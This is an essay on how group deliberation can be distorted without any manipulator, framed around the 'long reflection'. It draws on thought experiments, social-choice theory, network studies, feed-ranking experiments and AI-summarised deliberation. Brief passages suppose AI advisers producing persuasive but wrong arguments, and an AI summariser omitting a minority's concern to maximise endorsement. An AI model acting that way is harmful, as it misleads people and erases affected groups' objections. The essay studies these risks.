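# How collective deliberation can be distorted without anyone manipulating it

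## What is distorted deliberation, and how can it happen with no manipulator?

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, works out its values before making irreversible choices about its future. Its best-known advocates are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. *What is existential security* quotes Ord's three-part strategy: reduce existential risk (the risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential) to a level where it stays low, hold the long reflection, then achieve that potential. Ord has guessed that the reflection would last centuries or more, and MacAskill once spoke of ten billion people debating for ten thousand years. Ordinary life would continue, and only steps that could permanently determine the long-run future, such as settling other galaxies, would have to wait.

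MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, "viatopia". In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, the research organisation where he works, he describes it as a state of society from which a nearly ideal future is likely, even though nobody yet knows what that future looks like. He offers it as an alternative to two other approaches. One is designing a utopia, and past utopias tend to look dreadful to later generations. The other is fixing urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. His provisional list of ingredients includes very low catastrophic risk, open options, and collective deliberation structured so that better arguments win out over time. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he compared the aim to the US Constitutional Convention, in that society would lock in a deliberative process that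 leaves room for experiment but keep the outcome open.

A plan like this exists because nobody knows what the best future looks like, so nobody can judge the reflection by whether it led to that future. The main reason to trust its conclusion is therefore the procedure people used to reach it.

How bad a poor procedure would be depends partly on what values are. Readers argued about this in response to *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), a post by Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on AI safety. One compared reflection to factoring an enormous number. You find the factors 2 and 7, search for a century, find no more, and are still wrong, though nobody has misled you. Another reader objected that a number has its factors regardless of what anyone does, whereas on a broadly Humean view, where values come from the valuer, the output of reflection *is* the goal. A bad procedure does damage on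 both views, but on the Humean one nobody could check the conclusion against an independent answer, even in principle.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord writes that truth is only one of the things that help an idea spread and stick, and that it counts for more where people encourage rigorous debate. If Ord is right, two equally sincere societies with different habits of debate could settle on different beliefs without anyone lying.

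### A test

Suppose a town asks a panel of a hundred residents whether to build a dam. Forty organisations send in submissions, and a clerk puts them in a binder in alphabetical order. The panel members read the first dozen carefully and skim the rest. The opponents have names like the Anglers' Association and the Birdwatchers' Trust, while most of the supporters come late in the alphabet. The panel votes against the dam, 56 to 44. Now suppose the same people started afresh with the submissions in reverse order and voted for the dam, 53 to 47. Everyone was sincere both times, and nobody chose the order to help a side, but the result changed with the order of the submissions, which has no bearing on whether the town should build a dam.

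Agentless distortion is a shift of this kind: a systematic change in what a group concludes, which comes from how its deliberation is organised, which nobody intended, and which no reason bearing on the question explains. The test for it can be put a little more formally. Let *x* stand for the people, the evidence and the arguments available at the start, and let *f* be some feature of the process that is no reason for either answer. Let *C*(*x*, *f*) be the share of the group that ends up in favour. Then compare the averages over many runs:

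*D* = E[*C*(*x*, *f*₁)] − E[*C*(*x*, *f*₂)]

If *D* is not zero, the process is sensitive to something it should ignore. A panel can't forget its first deliberation and start again, so an experimenter would randomly assign many comparable panels to one order or the other.

"The people" means everyone whose reflection it is supposed to be, so a rule that decides which of them turn up is part of the process, and the experimenter may vary it. "The arguments available" means the pool at the start. Which of those arguments get heard can differ from run to run, and that is often how the distortion happens. Someone also has to judge what counts as "no reason". The alphabet is an easy case, but time is harder, because a panel with an extra week may notice a flaw in the flood estimates and change its mind for that reason, which is how deliberation should work.

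The test shows that order affects the panel's answer, but it does not show which order, if either, gives the undistorted answer.

A town that makes the wrong decision about its dam can vote differently on the next one. A civilisation could not correct an irreversible choice that way, but it would have had centuries beforehand to notice the effect of alphabetical order. So the factors that bias a weekend panel would not necessarily all bias a long reflection as much.

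### Error, persuasion, manipulation, negligence

Random error moves votes too. A panel member sleeps badly, or a microphone fails during somebody's best point. Over many panels such accidents push both ways and the average stays put, while the alphabet pushes the same way every time. With only one panel to look at, nobody could tell the two apart. (For a society that decides once, a large random error would be just as costly. But more panels would help against it, and more panels with the same binder would only repeat the tilt.)

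Legitimate persuasion also shifts averages. If an engineer shows that the valley floor cannot bear the weight of the dam, and every panel that hears her votes no, the average has shifted because she gave the panels a reason to vote no. She has added to the evidence, so *x* is no longer the same.

Manipulation is harder to identify, because it can leave the same traces as an honest process. If a clerk knew that people skim and ordered the binder to turn them against the dam, the vote would again be 56 to 44. Comparing panels would reveal the tilt in both cases, but to tell the dishonest clerk from the honest one, you would have to know why the binder was in that order. Philosophers dispute whether manipulation requires intent, but a clerk who intends to sway the vote is manipulating the panel on any view.

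A clerk who heard complaints about the order from three earlier panels but never got round to shuffling is at fault, even though she did not intend the result. The discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* also concerns negligence. One reader takes the post to mean that much of the danger from AI may come from negligent events that nobody intends, which would fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that "accident" sounds to him like blame when a company ships a faulty product, such as Boeing's 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that no specific person or organisation was at fault.

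Ordinary usage will probably not settle this, so it helps to judge negligence and agentless distortion separately. Negligence concerns how someone acted, while agentless distortion concerns how a process affects conclusions. "Agentless" means only that nobody aimed at the effect, so a case can involve both.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) spent much of his career studying the conditions of honest public argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, his early history of the European public sphere blamed economic elites who used their ownership of the media to manufacture public opinion. Gross (2010), in *Systematically Distorted Communication*, reconstructs a subtler notion, which gives the paper its title, from remarks scattered across Habermas's work. Communication that aims at mutual understanding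 can fail through manipulation, where one party deceives another about his aims. It can also fail because at least one party deceives himself. He believes he is trying to reach an understanding, but he is in fact pursuing some other end and has ceded control of the exchange, perhaps to a family dynamic, a government or a special interest.

Gross takes an example from Victor Klemperer, a rabbi's son who survived the Third Reich and recorded its language. On the run near the end of the war, Klemperer befriended a pharmacist who opposed the war and disliked Hitler's arrogance toward other nations, since her own grandmother was Lithuanian. Klemperer suggested that the same argument might apply to the Jews. She replied that this was a somewhat different case, and after an air raid she burst out that it was a Jewish war after all, though she was not trying to mislead anybody.

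Habermas's contribution is the sincere participant who is not in charge of her own reasoning. Gross adds that such distortion is by definition invisible to its victims, so asking people whether the discussion seemed fair would not reveal it. But most of Gross's cases still involve deliberate influence. The Nazi state spread that language on purpose. In another case, American doctors' prescribing follows drug companies' promotions, which the companies design to have that effect. Only his third case, sexist language, comes close to having no author. Gross also writes that those who benefit from unequal power intervene to preserve their gains. The alphabetical binder falls outside the concept because its readers are just tired, not secretly pursuing anything.

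The concept is modeled on neurosis, which raises a further difficulty. Habermas's translator Thomas McCarthy objected that a society has no precise equivalent of the patient's suffering and resistance, or of the long working-through with an analyst, but Habermas kept the analogy.

Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007) describes something closer to a distortion with no manipulator. Fricker, a British philosopher, uses the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where a gap in a society's shared concepts leaves some people unable to understand an important part of their experience, or to make others understand it. Her central example is Carmita Wood, who gave up a job at Cornell University in the 1970s because a professor kept making physical advances. When Wood applied for unemployment insurance, she had no accepted name for her reason for leaving. She cited personal reasons, and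 the authorities rejected her claim. The phrase "sexual harassment" came out of meetings where women compared such experiences. The professor wronged Wood, but on Fricker's account nobody perpetrated the gap in the language, which existed because women had had little part in the professions that supply a society with its shared concepts.

The test works poorly on Wood's case because the argument she needed was not in the pool. A comparison that holds the available arguments fixed would miss the distortion. Detecting a missing concept would require holding people's experiences fixed and varying who gets to help name them. That experiment is much harder, but it may be more important for a long reflection, since a society asking what is worth wanting could easily lack some of the words it needs.

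The idea also appears in writing about AI. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that analysts sorted the dangers into misuse and accidents, and so looked only at the last link in a causal chain. They proposed adding a structural perspective. Their historical example is the outbreak of the First World War, which some scholars partly blame on European railways. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but their interlocking timetables called for fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

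People who analyse a harm as misuse or accident look for one agent who could have greatly reduced it by acting differently. Those who analyse it structurally start by assuming that, in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off. This gives us a second check for the dam panel. If we replace the clerk with another honest clerk who follows the same filing rule, the tilt remains.

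Still, most of the structures in their article are incentives, and the people responding to them often make choices they can see are risky. Before a fatal crash in 2018, for example, engineers at Uber had turned off a self-driving car's emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' and they wanted to impress a new chief executive. A later post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, accepts that structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse, and warns that a category of risks in which structure is "especially important" would have vague boundaries. Structure can also distort deliberation without anyone making a choice that looks risky, as on the dam panel.

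The same post equates one of its ideas with what Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, calls a robust agent-agnostic process. Critch introduced the phrase in a 2021 essay for processes that lead to much the same result whichever agents carry them out. If one agent drops out or reforms, another takes over its role. This raises the question of how hard a distortion is to remove. The binder's distortion has no agent behind it but is easy to remove, because a single clerk could fix it with a new rule about shuffling. If a newspaper gives up alarming headlines and loses its readers to a rival that still runs them, the distortion remains for those readers.

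*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, combines several of these ideas. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, such as through voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems have always needed people to work, fight, pay taxes, and make and pass on culture. If AI takes over those roles because it fills them better or more cheaply, the need for people fades, and with it much of the pressure to serve them. People's loss of influence over one system then weakens their influence over the others. For instance, firms that no longer depend on workers can use their wealth to shape laws, and a state that no longer depends on taxpayers has less reason to listen when they object. All this can happen without any AI plotting against anyone, as each person who adopts AI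 seeks only some local gain.

The part about culture matters most for a society trying to reflect. If AI systems write, select and discuss most of the ideas in circulation, ideas could thrive for reasons that have little to do with whether they are true or good for people. This could happen without a manipulator, because none of the many agents involved aims at the overall result. However, the outcome in question, a loss of human influence, is broader than a shift in what people conclude. The case also rests on proposed mechanisms and historical comparison, which help us understand how the danger could arise but don't establish how likely it is.

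### Advisers who mean well

Wei Dai has argued for years that AI advisers may fail to protect people from this even if they are honest and well-intentioned. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike the ones they trained on, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. An "aligned" AI, meaning one that sincerely tries to do what its users want, could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in situations so novel, that their moral development could not keep up. While trying to help, it could also come up with arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Dai adds that such an AI might speed progress in a direction that is bad compared with a world with no AI but good compared with a world with only unaligned AI.

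Some readers found the parallel with machine learning too quick because people, unlike image classifiers, can reason explicitly and so notice when they are out of their depth. Dai grants that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other. But sometimes both err in the same direction, as in motivated thinking, and sometimes people are so confident in one that they override the other. Another commenter argued that reflection itself is the unsafe part, which would be a problem for any plan to spend ten thousand years reflecting. A grand theory of society may call for killing a whole class of people, and people refuse to act on it because of a gut feeling that killing so many is wrong.

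A deeper objection is that if a person's values are the standard, it is unclear what they could fail to match, and so how they could be corrupted at all. Dai tentatively replies that our values probably "make sense" only across a small region of possible situations. Outside it they start to behave more or less at random, so it seems wrong to treat whatever comes out there as what someone really wants. The reply depends on this claim about unfamiliar situations, which can be doubted. Perhaps people facing something wholly new have to decide how to extend their values, and several ways of doing so are legitimate. Even then, the order in which people learn things could matter more than anyone would like, because everything you learn frames what you learn later. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* asks whether a plan for solving ethics that begins with learning a lot of facts should start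 with world history or with Eastern philosophy. An AI tutor has to begin somewhere too, so it raises the same problem as the binder, with one reader and far more material.

Dai's post lists human weaknesses that more thinking time would not fix. People are bad at philosophy and poorly calibrated about how bad they are. Their thinking also easily goes badly wrong, with or without a manipulator, through flattery or plausible-sounding systems of thought such as Objectivism and dialectical materialism. Ord replied that he agrees with much of this and sees fixing such flaws as part of the long reflection rather than an alternative to it, though he is not sure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful statement.

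Ord and Dai still seem to disagree about which comes first. In Ord's book, existential security comes before the reflection. Dai thinks humanity can be secure only once the correction has largely finished, because in the early stages nothing seems able to guarantee that the process won't drift somewhere bad and stay there, or that people won't end it too soon out of shared overconfidence. If Dai is right, a long reflection could fail even with every outside threat gone and everyone in it acting in good faith. Nobody has measured any of this. The argument relies on analogies with machine learning and episodes of human folly, and it establishes only that such a failure is possible.

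### Somebody designed it

A sceptic can say that "agentless distortion" only means distortion whose agent nobody has found yet. Somebody put the submissions in alphabetical order, and somebody at Uber turned off the brake. Wiblin and MacAskill agree that a handful of AI companies, or even a handful of people inside them, currently decide how AI advisers use the discretion people give them.

The sceptic is right about many cases, including Gross's drug promotions. But some structures have no designer. No one designed the English vocabulary of 1970, which lacked a term for what happened to Wood. And a designer who chooses an arrangement doesn't necessarily intend all its effects. The honest clerk had to put the binder in some order and chose the alphabet because it makes submissions easy to find. The tilt depended on which groups happened to write in. One way to check for intent is to ask what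 each clerk would have done on learning that the order made no difference to the vote. The honest clerk would still have filed the submissions alphabetically, while the crooked clerk would have lost his reason for sorting them.

The honest clerk still bears responsibility. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguishes responsibility from blame. Her example is Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her flat when a developer converts the building. Sandy finds another flat within reach of her job, but she cannot raise a deposit of three months' rent and faces homelessness. The landlords and agents she deals with treat her decently and follow the rules. Young calls Sandy's position a structural injustice and argues that it should not be addressed by blaming someone for a past wrong. Instead, those who take part in the processes that produce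 such positions share a forward-looking responsibility to join with others in changing them. Critics have worried that a duty shared so widely obliges nobody in particular, but this is less of a problem in the clerk's case because she holds the binder.

Whether a distortion is agentless can also depend on who knows about it and when. Once someone has compared the panels and shown the clerk the result, she is negligent if she keeps the alphabetical order because shuffling is a bother. If she keeps it because she likes the votes it produces, she has become the crooked clerk, even though the binder is the same as before.

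The hardest cases are designs that nobody chose for the views they favour. Suppose a discussion platform tests a hundred layouts and keeps the one on which people spend the most time, and that layout happens to favour one side of a moral argument. The engineers meant to increase time spent and may never have looked at the argument. It is fair to say that they should have, and that the company is responsible. But firing them would not remove the bias as long as their successors worked to the same target.

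## How can the arrangement of information change what a society concludes?

Alphabetical order swung the dam vote because the panel members got tired and skimmed. Even if a panel read every page carefully, the order in which it made its decisions could still determine the outcome. Order is one part of a society's information architecture, the arrangements that determine who sees which claims, from whom, in what order, and how those claims are summarized.

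### Order

Suppose three councillors vote on three connected statements about the dam.

| | *p*: a serious flood is likely | If *p* then *q*: if a serious flood is likely, the town should build the dam | *q*: the town should build the dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each councillor's views are consistent. B expects a flood but would rather move the houses, while C thinks a likely flood would justify a dam but doesn't expect one. The majority's views are inconsistent, because its first two views imply that the town should build the dam, and its third is that the town shouldn't.

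Now suppose the council considers the statements one at a time, and each decision binds the later ones. If it starts with *p* and "if *p* then *q*", it has to accept *q*, and the town gets a dam that two of the three councillors oppose. If it starts with *q*, it rejects the dam and has to overrule the majority on whichever statement comes last. When *p* comes second, the council accepts that a flood is likely and must then deny that this would justify a dam. When "if *p* then *q*" comes second, the council must deny that a flood is likely. All three councillors vote sincerely and never change their minds, yet the council can end up with any of three official positions, depending on the order.

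The philosopher Christian List's *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004) works out when the order of decisions can change the outcome. In one example, a government has three members, and a different pair of them supports each of three spending increases, on education, health care and defence. All three members oppose a tax rise, and all agree that the government could afford any two of the increases without raising taxes, but not all three. If the members vote on tax first, they rule out a tax rise, approve two increases and have to block the third. If they vote on tax last, they have already approved all three increases and must raise taxes, which every member opposes.

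Under a rule List calls "priority to the past", earlier decisions bind later ones. When one person follows this rule, the order in which she considers statements can lead her to opposite answers only if her initial views contradict each other. Order can affect a group's answer even when every member is perfectly rational, because the majority views can still be inconsistent. List considers rules that turn the votes on each statement into a group decision on it. He proves that if such a rule weighs everyone equally and the process always yields an answer, some combinations of consistent individual opinions will make the outcome depend on the order. The theorem doesn't show how common those combinations are.

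How much this matters for a long reflection depends on whether early decisions bind. They often do in law, where courts follow precedent, and in politics, where breaking a commitment damages credibility. A society with centuries to think could reopen the flood question and notice the contradiction. It would still have to choose which majority to overrule, and the three votes alone don't determine which. Some orders, unlike one set by the calendar, also have a justification. A council might decide to settle its premises before its conclusion because it regards them as more basic, and List's model allows for that reading.

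The order in which one person considers questions can also change their conclusion if their first inclinations conflict. In another of List's examples, someone is inclined to believe that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that this freedom would rule out compulsory national service. He is also inclined to believe that national service reduces youth crime, and that this would justify it. He rejects national service if he starts from freedom and accepts it if he starts from crime, though his inferences are valid both times. Gold and List (2004) use the model in *Framing as Path Dependence* to explain framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same problem is described in different words.

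Moral reflection may be especially sensitive to the order in which a person hears arguments. Philosophers often picture it as a search for reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles fit her judgments about particular cases. Suppose she becomes more attached to her principles each time she reaches such a fit. If she first hears arguments about suffering, she may settle on a principle about reducing it, and years later treat arguments about fairness as puzzles to solve using that principle. Hearing the same arguments in the opposite order may lead her to settle on a principle about fairness and treat suffering as the puzzle.

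This is a model of a thinker, and how closely real people resemble it is an open question. If they do resemble it, a society that taught everyone the same curriculum would bias everyone's conclusions in the same direction. Teaching each person the material in a random order would remove this shared bias, although each person's conclusions would still depend on the order they happened to get.

### Who hears whom

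People also take cues from what others seem to think, and they mostly see the opinions of people they know. Suppose that in a village of fifteen, the doctor, the teacher and the shopkeeper want a dam and the other twelve villagers don't. The three supporters don't know one another, but each knows eight of the twelve opponents. Each opponent knows two supporters and one other opponent. Every opponent therefore sees 67 per cent support among the people she knows, although only 20 per cent of the village wants the dam.

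Suppose the three supporters are instead ordinary villagers, any three of the twelve. No ordinary villager knows more than one supporter among her three acquaintances, and the doctor knows at most three among his eight. Support is still 20 per cent, but nobody sees majority support for the dam among their acquaintances.

Lerman, Yan and Wu named this effect in *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (2015). They trace it to the friendship paradox, which is that people have, on average, fewer friends than their friends have, because well-connected people are friends with so many others. They generated networks of 10,000 members, with a few hubs and many poorly connected members, and gave 5 per cent of the members some trait. In the most uneven networks, 60 to 80 per cent of members could see the trait in most of their neighbours. In a real network of political blogs, a trait held by 20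 per cent of the blogs could look like a majority to 60 or 70 per cent of them. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) describes a karate club with 34 members. If eight well-placed members held an unpopular belief, all but two of the others would find it among at least half of their friends.

In these cases the researchers chose who held the trait, so the figures show how large the illusion can get, not how often it occurs. It may be rare unless well-connected people think differently from everyone else. *Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues, 2026) proves that if everyone has the same chance of holding an opinion, the probability that more than half of a network is under the illusion falls to zero as the network grows. When opinions depend on how many ties people have, the probability still falls to zero if the ties form purely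 at random. But it can rise to one in a model with hubs, which looks more like real social networks. Opinions can depend on the number of ties without anyone planning it. For example, the paper cites evidence that highly connected people vote more liberally.

All these results concern what people see. To model how this affects what people believe, Lerman and colleagues use a threshold model, in which someone permanently adopts a view once enough of her acquaintances hold it. With a threshold of one half, all twelve opponents in the first village would change their minds at once, while nobody in the second would. Real villagers can ask the doctor for his reasons, and they can hold a vote and publish the count, which would quickly end the illusion. A society reflecting for centuries could run polls too, though it would have to think to ask the right question.

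In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions* (*Nature*, 2019), Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues measured votes as well as exposure. They recruited 2,520 people online and put them into 24-player games, each with two parties of twelve. For four minutes, players could keep changing their declared vote while watching a running poll of six other players. If a party's final share of the vote passed 60 per cent, its members earned the larger prize and their opponents earned a quarter as much. If neither party did, nobody earned a prize. Players therefore wanted their own party to win but had reason to prefer losing to deadlock.

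In the main comparison, the researchers changed only who appeared in whose poll. Every player appeared in the same number of polls, so no individual had more influence than another. But a party can still spread its influence well or badly. Suppose all twelve Yellow players and six of the twelve Purple players see four Yellows and two Purples, while the other six Purple players see only Purples. Eighteen of the 24 players then see a Yellow majority, and Purple wastes much of its influence on six people who already agree with it. Politicians do something similar when they gerrymander by packing the other side's voters into a few districts.

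Stewart and colleagues measure the imbalance with an "influence gap." Each player has an "influence assortment" based on Δ, the share of her poll that comes from her own party. It equals Δ if that share is at least one half, and −(1 − Δ) otherwise. The influence gap is one party's average assortment minus the other's. In the example, Yellow's average is 2/3 and Purple's is 1/6, because six Purple players score 1 and six score −2/3. The gap is therefore 1/2, as it is in the gerrymandered games.

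In those games the favoured party won 57 per cent of the vote on average, and as much as 67 per cent. In games with balanced polls the vote split about evenly. When the players in both parties mostly saw their own side, neither party gained, but the share of games that reached a decision fell from 55 to 15 per cent. The researchers also planted bots that always declared for their own party. When they placed six bots to help one side, that side won an average of 53 per cent of the vote.

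A strategist can design a network like this, but it can also arise by chance. Stewart and colleagues simulated 100,000 larger networks in which they assigned members to parties at random, and found that sizeable gaps arose easily. In some simulations, a party half the size of its rival won most of the votes. Using records of who co-sponsored whose bills, they also found significant gaps in six of eight European legislative chambers. They found more in online political discussion before American elections. These real-world findings concern who was in a position to influence whom, and don't establish that the gaps changed any actual decision.

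The game is close to an ideal test of distortion without manipulation, because the researchers assigned people at random and varied a feature that gave them no reason to prefer Yellow. But Yellow and Purple stood for nothing, so players had no arguments to weigh and switched sides to avoid ending up with nothing. The experiment is therefore better evidence about decisions than about beliefs. A group that badly wants agreement can drift toward whatever seems to be winning, and a society under pressure to finish deliberating might do the same.

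### What appears first

On most social media platforms, an algorithm sets the order of the posts each user sees, much as the alphabet set the order of the submissions in the binder. This ranking clearly affects what people read, but its effect on what they think has been harder to establish, and some of the largest experiments found none. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes experiments in which researchers changed people's feeds on Facebook and Instagram. One group reduced the content users saw from politically like-minded sources, and another reduced the number of reshared posts. Neither change reduced polarised attitudes, although related work had found that feed ranking and resharing strongly affected which political content people saw.

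Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, did find an effect on opinions. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Moving in the other direction had no comparable effect.

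According to the University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, the asymmetry arose because users kept following accounts the algorithm had shown them. Posts from those accounts continued to fill their chronological feeds after the algorithm was turned off. This could also explain some of the earlier null results. A summary by the science news service Scimex, *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, gives the number of participants as 4,965 and adds that the Meta experiments could not rule out an effect from before they began. Someone who has used an algorithmic feed for years may already have the opinions it tends to produce.

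The X result concerns what people conclude, and it suggests that removing a distorting arrangement won't necessarily undo its effects. But the shift was in opinions about current issues, and the researchers detected no change in which party people identified with. The experiment also lasted only seven weeks, so it provides little evidence about effects over centuries. It doesn't show whether anyone at X wanted the tilt, which might come from an algorithm that only rewards engagement or from one that somebody had adjusted to favour conservatives. The chronological feed isn't a neutral standard either, since it favours people who post often.

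Other experiments measure how people feel about their opponents, which lies somewhere between exposure and a conclusion. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes one that used a browser extension to re-rank posts without the platform's cooperation. Users felt more hostile to the other party when the researchers moved posts with anti-democratic attitudes and partisan hostility up the feed, and less hostile when they moved such posts down. The paper also presents a controlled experiment on exposure, in which rankings that combined personalisation with a reward for engagement led people to consume more ideologically extreme content.

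*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms in a field experiment, four of them designed to reduce polarisation. Of ten outcomes specified in advance, three changed significantly: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time there. Political knowledge, empathy between groups and support for partisan violence did not. So a ranking can change how warmly people regard the other side without detectably changing what they know about politics.

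Simulations let researchers try more arrangements than a platform would allow, but so far they mostly measure attention. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 13,835 simulated users, each run by a language model, engaged with news most when it was moved to the top of their feeds. Adding more news or attaching a celebrity's name to it had smaller effects.

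Larooij and Törnberg (2025) ask in *Can We Fix Social Media?* whether ranking algorithms are the main problem. They built a minimal platform where 500 simulated users could post, repost and follow one another. A language model played each user, using a profile based on an American election survey. After 10,000 steps, users mostly followed people from their own party. The top tenth of users had 75 to 80 per cent of the followers, and a tenth of the posts received 90 per cent of the reposts. More partisan users attracted slightly more attention, with correlations of about 0.1.

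Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms, but their basic platform did contain a simple one. Half of each ten-post timeline came from accounts the user followed, and the other half consisted of highly reposted posts by strangers. A version that replaced those popular posts with the most recent ones is a better test of their claim. In that version, inequality in followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51 on the Gini index, where 0 means that everyone has the same number and 1 means that one user has them all. Inequality in reposts fell from 0.94 to 0.73. The popularity ranking therefore caused much of the inequality, but substantial inequality remained without it. Political sorting did not fall, and the link between extremity and attention became stronger, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more.

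Another fix, promoting posts that scored well on empathy and reasoning, weakened the link between partisanship and attention but also concentrated attention on a few posts. Showing people more posts from the other party changed almost nothing, because they kept engaging with their own side.

The simulation measures who gets seen, not whether anyone's opinions change. Its results also depend on how well a language model imitates a partisan. Larooij and Törnberg found similar patterns with three different models, which gives some reassurance, but all three could have learned the same stereotypes. If the result holds for people, a long reflection could not avoid unequal attention just by banning ranking algorithms, because people's choices about what to repeat would recreate some of it.

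### Summaries

Nobody can read what a million people think, so a large society must rely on summaries. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) argue that every method of summarising builds in an assumption about what makes the result representative. Opinion polls rely on the assumption that a random sample can stand for everyone. Platforms such as Pol.is let people write statements and vote on one another's, then pick out those that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. Language models can write a summary of free-form opinions. They also argue that a public has no single will that exists apart from such procedures, so a summary has no existing will to reproduce, though it can still be reasonable or unreasonable.

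A summary can leave out a minority's concern without anyone intending it. Suppose the town asks an AI system to write a statement that as many residents as possible will endorse. The dam would flood a graveyard that matters to 15 of the 100 residents. A draft that omits the graveyard wins the support of the other 85. A draft that includes it wins those 15 but loses 25 of the others, who think the point is exaggerated, leaving it with 75. The system picks the first draft because it has more support, and anyone who reads only the statement never learns about the graveyard.

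The Habermas Machine, the best-known system of this kind, did better than the example suggests. Tessler and co-authors presented it in 2024. It drafts group statements from people's opinions, predicts who will endorse them and revises them after criticism. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reviews the results. More than 5,700 people took part in the evaluations, over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and groups became less polarised. The statements also included dissenting views instead of simply reflecting the majority's. This is evidence that AI summaries don't have to leave out minority views. However, approval is a poor measure of omission, because people can like a statement that leaves out somebody else's objection.

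Zaghouani proposes measuring omission directly. Software would give each important criticism *x* a weight, sal(*x*), and find the clause *c* in the summary *s* that comes closest to it in meaning. The "erasure" score adds up what is missing:

Erasure(*s*) = Σ sal(*x*) × (1 − max sim(*c*, *x*))

Here sim measures similarity and equals 1 for a perfect match. If the objection about the graveyard has a weight of 1 and the closest clause has a similarity of 0.3, the objection adds 0.7 to the score. A system could then choose summaries by balancing endorsement against erasure.

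A summary that mentions the graveyard only to dismiss it might still score well on this measure. Somebody also has to decide which criticisms are important and how much erasure to accept in exchange for endorsement, and Zaghouani wants participants to help make the second choice. The proposal includes no results from real deliberations, so it doesn't show how often AI summaries under-represent minorities. Researchers could test this directly by comparing how often majority and minority points appear in the summary, but that would measure only which points readers see. To find out whether the omissions change conclusions, they would have to randomly assign panels to receive either the summary or the full record, then compare their votes.

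## How can selection favour some views regardless of the reasons for them?

Giving a panel the full record instead of a summary would not help much if the panel leaned one way before it met. Suppose the town asks for volunteers. Half its residents want the dam and half oppose it, but the meetings fall on weekday mornings, when retired anglers are free and commuters are at work. If one opponent in ten and one supporter in twenty turn up, opponents will outnumber supporters two to one.

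In a selection effect, some views come to prevail because of who takes part or what people pass on, not because anyone has found better reasons for them. Selection can also act on claims, when specialists repeat and teach some more than others, and on whole groups, when the people who hold a view come to outnumber or outspend everyone else.

### Who takes part

Random sampling is the obvious remedy. The political scientist James Fishkin designed a method called the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in moderated small groups and question experts, and then the organisers survey them again.

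A fair sample of people can still have a skewed discussion, because not everyone gets an equal hearing. People who want approval keep quiet about their disagreements, and those with more education or confidence may do most of the talking. In *On a danger of deliberative democracy*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned of group polarization, in which people who discuss a question tend to move further in the direction they already leaned.

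Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn looked for such effects in *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022). They pooled 21 deliberative polls, most of them British or American, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. They put attitudes on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how each group changed:

- Homogenization is the fall in the spread of the group's attitudes (the standard deviation before discussion minus the standard deviation after it).
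- Polarization is how far the group's average moved toward whichever end of the scale it started nearer to.
- Domination is how far the group's average moved toward the starting average of its advantaged members, meaning men, or people with above-median education or income.

A negative score means that the group moved the other way.

| | Average score | Share of cases with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
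| Homogenization | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Polarization | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Domination (by gender, education, income, or all three) | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

The effects are tiny. If people had mostly conformed and deferred, the averages should have been well above zero and the shares well above half. Just two members of a group of twenty can produce a homogenization score of 0.015, which is above the average, by each moving a tenth of the scale toward the middle. People did change their opinions, though. The average participant's attitude moved by about 0.2 in one direction or the other.

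This is good evidence against the claim that discussion inevitably moves people toward the majority or the privileged. But Luskin and his co-authors credit much of the result to the design of deliberative polls. Participants don't have to reach a group decision, moderators discourage them from announcing which option they favour, and organisers assign them to groups at random. Other formats sometimes produce all three effects. A long reflection has to end in some kind of decision, so it could not keep all of these protections throughout.

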